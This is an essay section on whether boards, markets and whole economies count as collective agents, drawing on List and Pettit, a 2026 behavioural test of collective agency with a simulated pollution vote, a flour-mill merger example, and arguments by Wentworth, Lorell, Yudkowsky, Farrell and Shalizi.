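Philosophers disagree about whether such a decision belongs to the company. Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts and intentions of individuals into a corporate decision, as Fourie explains. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that a group has intentions only in the as-if sense. He is right that people cast the votes and sign the lease, but someone who knew the board's procedure would predict the outcome correctly, while someone who went by each director's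 opinion of the shop would get it wrong.

Treating the board as a single mind can also mislead us. In the original case, Frank wants the shop to stay closed because he thinks the rent is too high. If he expects the board to vote on the conditions, he can pretend to believe that there aren't enough customers. That condition then fails by two votes to one, and the shop stays closed. An observer might conclude that the company no longer believes the neighbourhood has enough customers and would also refuse to buy a delivery van to serve it, but Frank might vote for the van.

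Clara and David's combined purchases of bread and rice fit no consistent set of preferences. They might discuss the contradiction if they shared a household budget, but a market has no meeting where anyone could notice it, and neither of them has a reason to care.

Markets do correct one kind of inconsistency. Suppose a contract that pays €1 if it rains tomorrow costs 65 cents, and a contract that pays €1 if it stays dry costs 30 cents. A trader can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of receiving €1. Traders who do this push the prices up until they total about €1. The market's forecasts become consistent because traders profit from correcting them. It is less obvious how anyone could profit from reconciling Clara's priorities with David's.

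### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

List and Pettit's definition requires us to look inside a group for its beliefs and aims. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) looks only at behaviour. It compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member's options and aims. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent that has one goal.

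The test is to change something, such as a cost or a member's preferences, and use the detailed model to work out what the members will do. We then make the corresponding change in the simple model and work out what the single agent would do. If the two predictions match for every change we consider, the group counts as a collective agent.

One of their examples is a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part of the system, the actor, chooses whatever action the other part, the critic, rates most highly. The critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but if a different action starts to bring the reward, the critic's ratings change and the actor switches to that action. Together they behave like a single agent that seeks rewards. In the same way, a cook who cares only about her taster's opinion and a taster who cares only about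 guessing what customers will like could run a restaurant that pleases its customers.

Members who want the same thing may still fail the test. Suppose one sister runs a bakery and the other a café, they share all the profit, and each can open on only one day of the weekend. Customers come only if both are open. The sisters earn €1,000 if they both open on Sunday and €2,000 if they both open on Saturday. If both are used to Sundays, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with Sunday. A single owner of both businesses would choose Saturday. Jørgensen and colleagues use an abstract game with this structure to show that a group with a shared goal isn't necessarily a collective agent. The sisters would pass if each chose her day assuming the other would adapt to it.

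Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule, whatever its actions lead to. A non-trivial agent must change its way of behaving in response to at least one change in its situation. They exclude trivial agents because anything can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one, and that the simple model keeps all the information the group's decision responds to.

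This seems to rule out Alchian's travellers, who would pick the same roads wherever the petrol was. But it doesn't rule out markets in general, because most real firms react when they start losing money.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their test in a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is:

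a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Here q is the pollution in a citizen's own country, Q is the world's total pollution, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. She gains from some pollution at home, perhaps because it comes with jobs, but suffers from pollution everywhere. Taxes or campaigns lower a by different amounts for different people.

The question is whether we can predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent with a formula of the same kind. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a change in their country's. They tested it on 500 new examples, and compared its errors with those of someone who assumes that the countries won't react at all:

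| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Error assuming no reaction | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the rule in the top row, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level that gives them the greatest total utility. A sum of the citizens' utility formulas has the same form as each of them, so the good result was certain in principle, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The success with the median vote is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country using that rule would behave like one agent.

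Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and that person's preferences decide the country's policy. Treating the country as an agent then gave predictions 9.3% worse than assuming no reaction. Part of the error was unavoidable, because nobody could know whom the lottery would pick. Once it has picked someone, the country behaves like one agent with that person's preferences, until the next draw picks someone else.

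Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, so it provides little evidence about real countries. But it supports List and Pettit's emphasis on procedures. The simulated countries had the same kinds of citizens under all three rules, and whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it combined its citizens' votes.

### Two flour mills before and after a merger

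We can apply the same test to the island's two flour mills. (The calculation is ours, not Jørgensen and colleagues'.) While the mills compete, their as-if goal is the potential, so the one-agent model is an imaginary manager who sets both mills' outputs to maximize the potential.

| Change | What the mills produce | What the imaginary manager would produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
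| A sack costs both mills €13 | 29 and 29 | 29 and 29 |
| A sack costs only one mill €13 | 28 and 31 | 28 and 31 |
| Buyers will pay €30 more a sack | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| The mills merge | 45 in total | 30 and 30 |

The model exactly predicts the response to every change in costs and demand, even one that affects only one mill. The industry passes the test for these changes, although its two members are rivals.

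The merger, by contrast, leaves technology, costs and demand the same, but output falls from 60 sacks to 45 because the new owner maximises total profit. The imaginary manager's formula doesn't depend on who owns the mills, so he would keep producing 60. The industry's supposed goal has therefore changed with its ownership.

Someone who thinks the industry was an agent can reply that the merger created a new one. A brain injury can also change a person's goals, and we don't conclude that the person never had any. The reply is reasonable because the modeller has to decide which changes the test should cover. But it means that the earlier goal depended on who owned the mills, so nobody could identify the flour market's goal without knowing that.

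A company can also protect its goal. Suppose the new owner pays each mill's manager based only on that mill's profit. The managers will compete, output will return to 60, and the owner will lose €225 a day. She can notice the loss and change how she pays them. When the mills were separate businesses, they also earned €225 a day less than they could have together, but no one had the authority to make them stop competing.

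### A market that nobody can exploit

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth recalled combining the efficient market hypothesis with coherence theorems. According to the hypothesis, nobody can reliably make money from a financial market's mistakes. The theorems concern whether others can drain a system of money. For example, someone who will pay a cent to swap bread for rice, another to swap rice for cheese and a third to swap cheese for bread will keep paying to end up where she started. The theorems seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit in this way must be maximising the expected value of some utility function. Wentworth therefore wondered what the market's utility function was.

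*Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a market doesn't have a utility function. It uses the example of a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if everyone agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. No one can make the committee pay for a series of changes that ends with its original order, yet it has no stable preference between the two toppings.

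Clara and David are a committee of this kind. Clara did better with the purchases they made when bread was cheap, and David did better with those they made when rice was cheap. Whichever set they have, either Clara or David will refuse to exchange it for the other. A single shopper with their combined record might pay to make the exchange and then pay again to reverse it.

According to Wentworth, the distribution of wealth in a financial market works like a hidden memory. Two markets can have the same prices today but hold different assets because different traders got rich in the past. The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. He concluded that a committee of agents is a better model of a market than a single agent.

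Four years later he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee can gain by signing a contract that gives them a single set of preferences. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, another AI researcher, who had published a version of his exchange with Wentworth as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

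Their example is also about pizza. David and John share one, get random offers to replace it, and accept only if both prefer the new topping. They score three of the toppings like this:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. John could promise to allow the first switch, and David could promise to allow the second. To keep the deal fair, they use a lottery to decide which promises take effect, with odds that leave the overall chance of anchovy the same.

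Suppose that without a contract, David and John have a 40% chance of getting mushroom, 20% anchovy and 40% pepperoni. A contract that changes these chances to 30%, 20% and 50% raises David's average score from 1.8 to 1.9 and John's from 2.2 to 2.3. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group's members will keep signing such contracts until the group behaves like one agent with one utility function.

*Why Not Subagents?* describes its argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and points out several gaps. David and John may disagree about which offers are likely, and then they may find no odds that suit them both. The value of a mushroom pizza may depend on how much time is left to trade it for something better. Negotiations can also break down. One commenter objected that the argument considers only a short-sighted committee, which compares each offer with what it has now. If a committee that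 plans ahead can avoid the loss in other ways, it doesn't need a single set of preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell also challenge economists with the argument that if a market doesn't behave like one agent, its members are missing out on gains. Someone could then make money by arranging contracts to capture those gains. But contracts cost money to negotiate and enforce, and sometimes the law forbids them. The contract that would make the two flour mills act as one agent is a cartel. A contract for a whole economy would need millions of parties, and many of the people affected haven't been born yet. Even if everybody signed, the resulting goal would depend on the terms, and need not be profit or growth.

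### Efficient markets and inefficient companies

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that even companies have consistent goals. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he writes of their "pseudo-goals" and observes that an outsider can often see a better way to achieve them than the company's own strategy. Employees work toward different ends, and an executive may give up company profit because she fears personal liability or has other things on her mind.

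Yudkowsky thinks that companies outperform individuals mainly on work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its best player, and would still have lost to the world champion. He thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

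This is a good argument against calling companies superintelligent, but a weaker one against saying that they have goals, because people are also inconsistent and make strategic mistakes. Yudkowsky says that humans don't meet the conditions of the coherence theorems either. If we still say that the driver wants to get home when she takes a slow route, we can also say that a company wants profit when it pursues it badly.

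He also points out that the share prices of large companies are efficient although the companies aren't, and that a share price often falls after the company does something stupid. So the stock market can forecast a company's profits better than its managers do. That doesn't make the market the better agent, because the managers can cancel the stupid project, while the market only lowers its estimate of the company's value.

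Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, explain how a system can process information without wanting anything. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes markets and bureaucracies as social technologies that rely on "coarse-grainings", simplified representations of something complicated. A price summarises the conditions under which people make and use a good, and official statistics summarise a population. Macaques do something similar on a smaller scale when they exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough consensus about who would win a fight. Each monkey uses this consensus to decide whether to fight, but we needn't suppose that the troop wants anything.

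Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies lack anything we could reasonably call intentionality, although people have regularly treated them as intelligent agents with good or bad intentions. In an earlier article for *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), they called markets and bureaucracies much older cousins of AI language models.

Others defend the agent description because it is useful. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that we often say a country wants something or a company is pursuing a new strategy, and that such statements can help predict events even if they are only approximations. In Farrell and Shalizi's terms, "the company wants profit" is itself a coarse-graining, since it leaves out the managers' quarrels but keeps what a supplier needs to know before negotiating with the company.

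The two sides disagree less about markets than they seem to. When a frost ruins the wheat harvest, Hayek's account of prices lets us predict that people will use less wheat, and adding that the market wants to save wheat doesn't improve the prediction. Farrell and Shalizi's claim looks too strong for bureaucracies, because an office that sets itself a target, measures its progress and changes its methods when it falls behind meets all of List's conditions.

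### The firm, the market and the whole economy

A large company is a collective agent. It has forecasts and targets, acts on them, and has procedures for dealing with contradictions between them. It can even do something none of its directors favours. But its goals last only as long as the people with authority over it maintain them, and its profit target is often narrower than long-run profit.

A market is not an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Its prices can work like beliefs, but it has no aims of its own. Some markets pass Jørgensen's test for a limited range of changes, and an economist who wants to know how a tax will affect the flour industry can treat it as one agent until ownership changes. A cartel that sets quotas, checks on its members and punishes cheats is an exception, because it has the kind of organisation that makes a company an agent. The company that runs a stock exchange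 is also an agent, but its goal of earning fees is different from any goal of the market it hosts.

The case for counting the whole economy as one agent is weaker still. Many economists model a country as a single imaginary household, but Kirman warned that such models can make wrong predictions, and Jørgensen's test would detect that kind of error. The imaginary household also usually aims at its own consumption and leisure, so even a successful model would not show that the economy pursues profit or accumulation.

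If we define capitalism broadly enough to include the state, the economy contains an organisation that can rank its goals. In 1942 the American government prioritised tanks over private cars. For the next three years, the economy behaved much more like one agent than it does in peacetime, and its main goal was to win the war.
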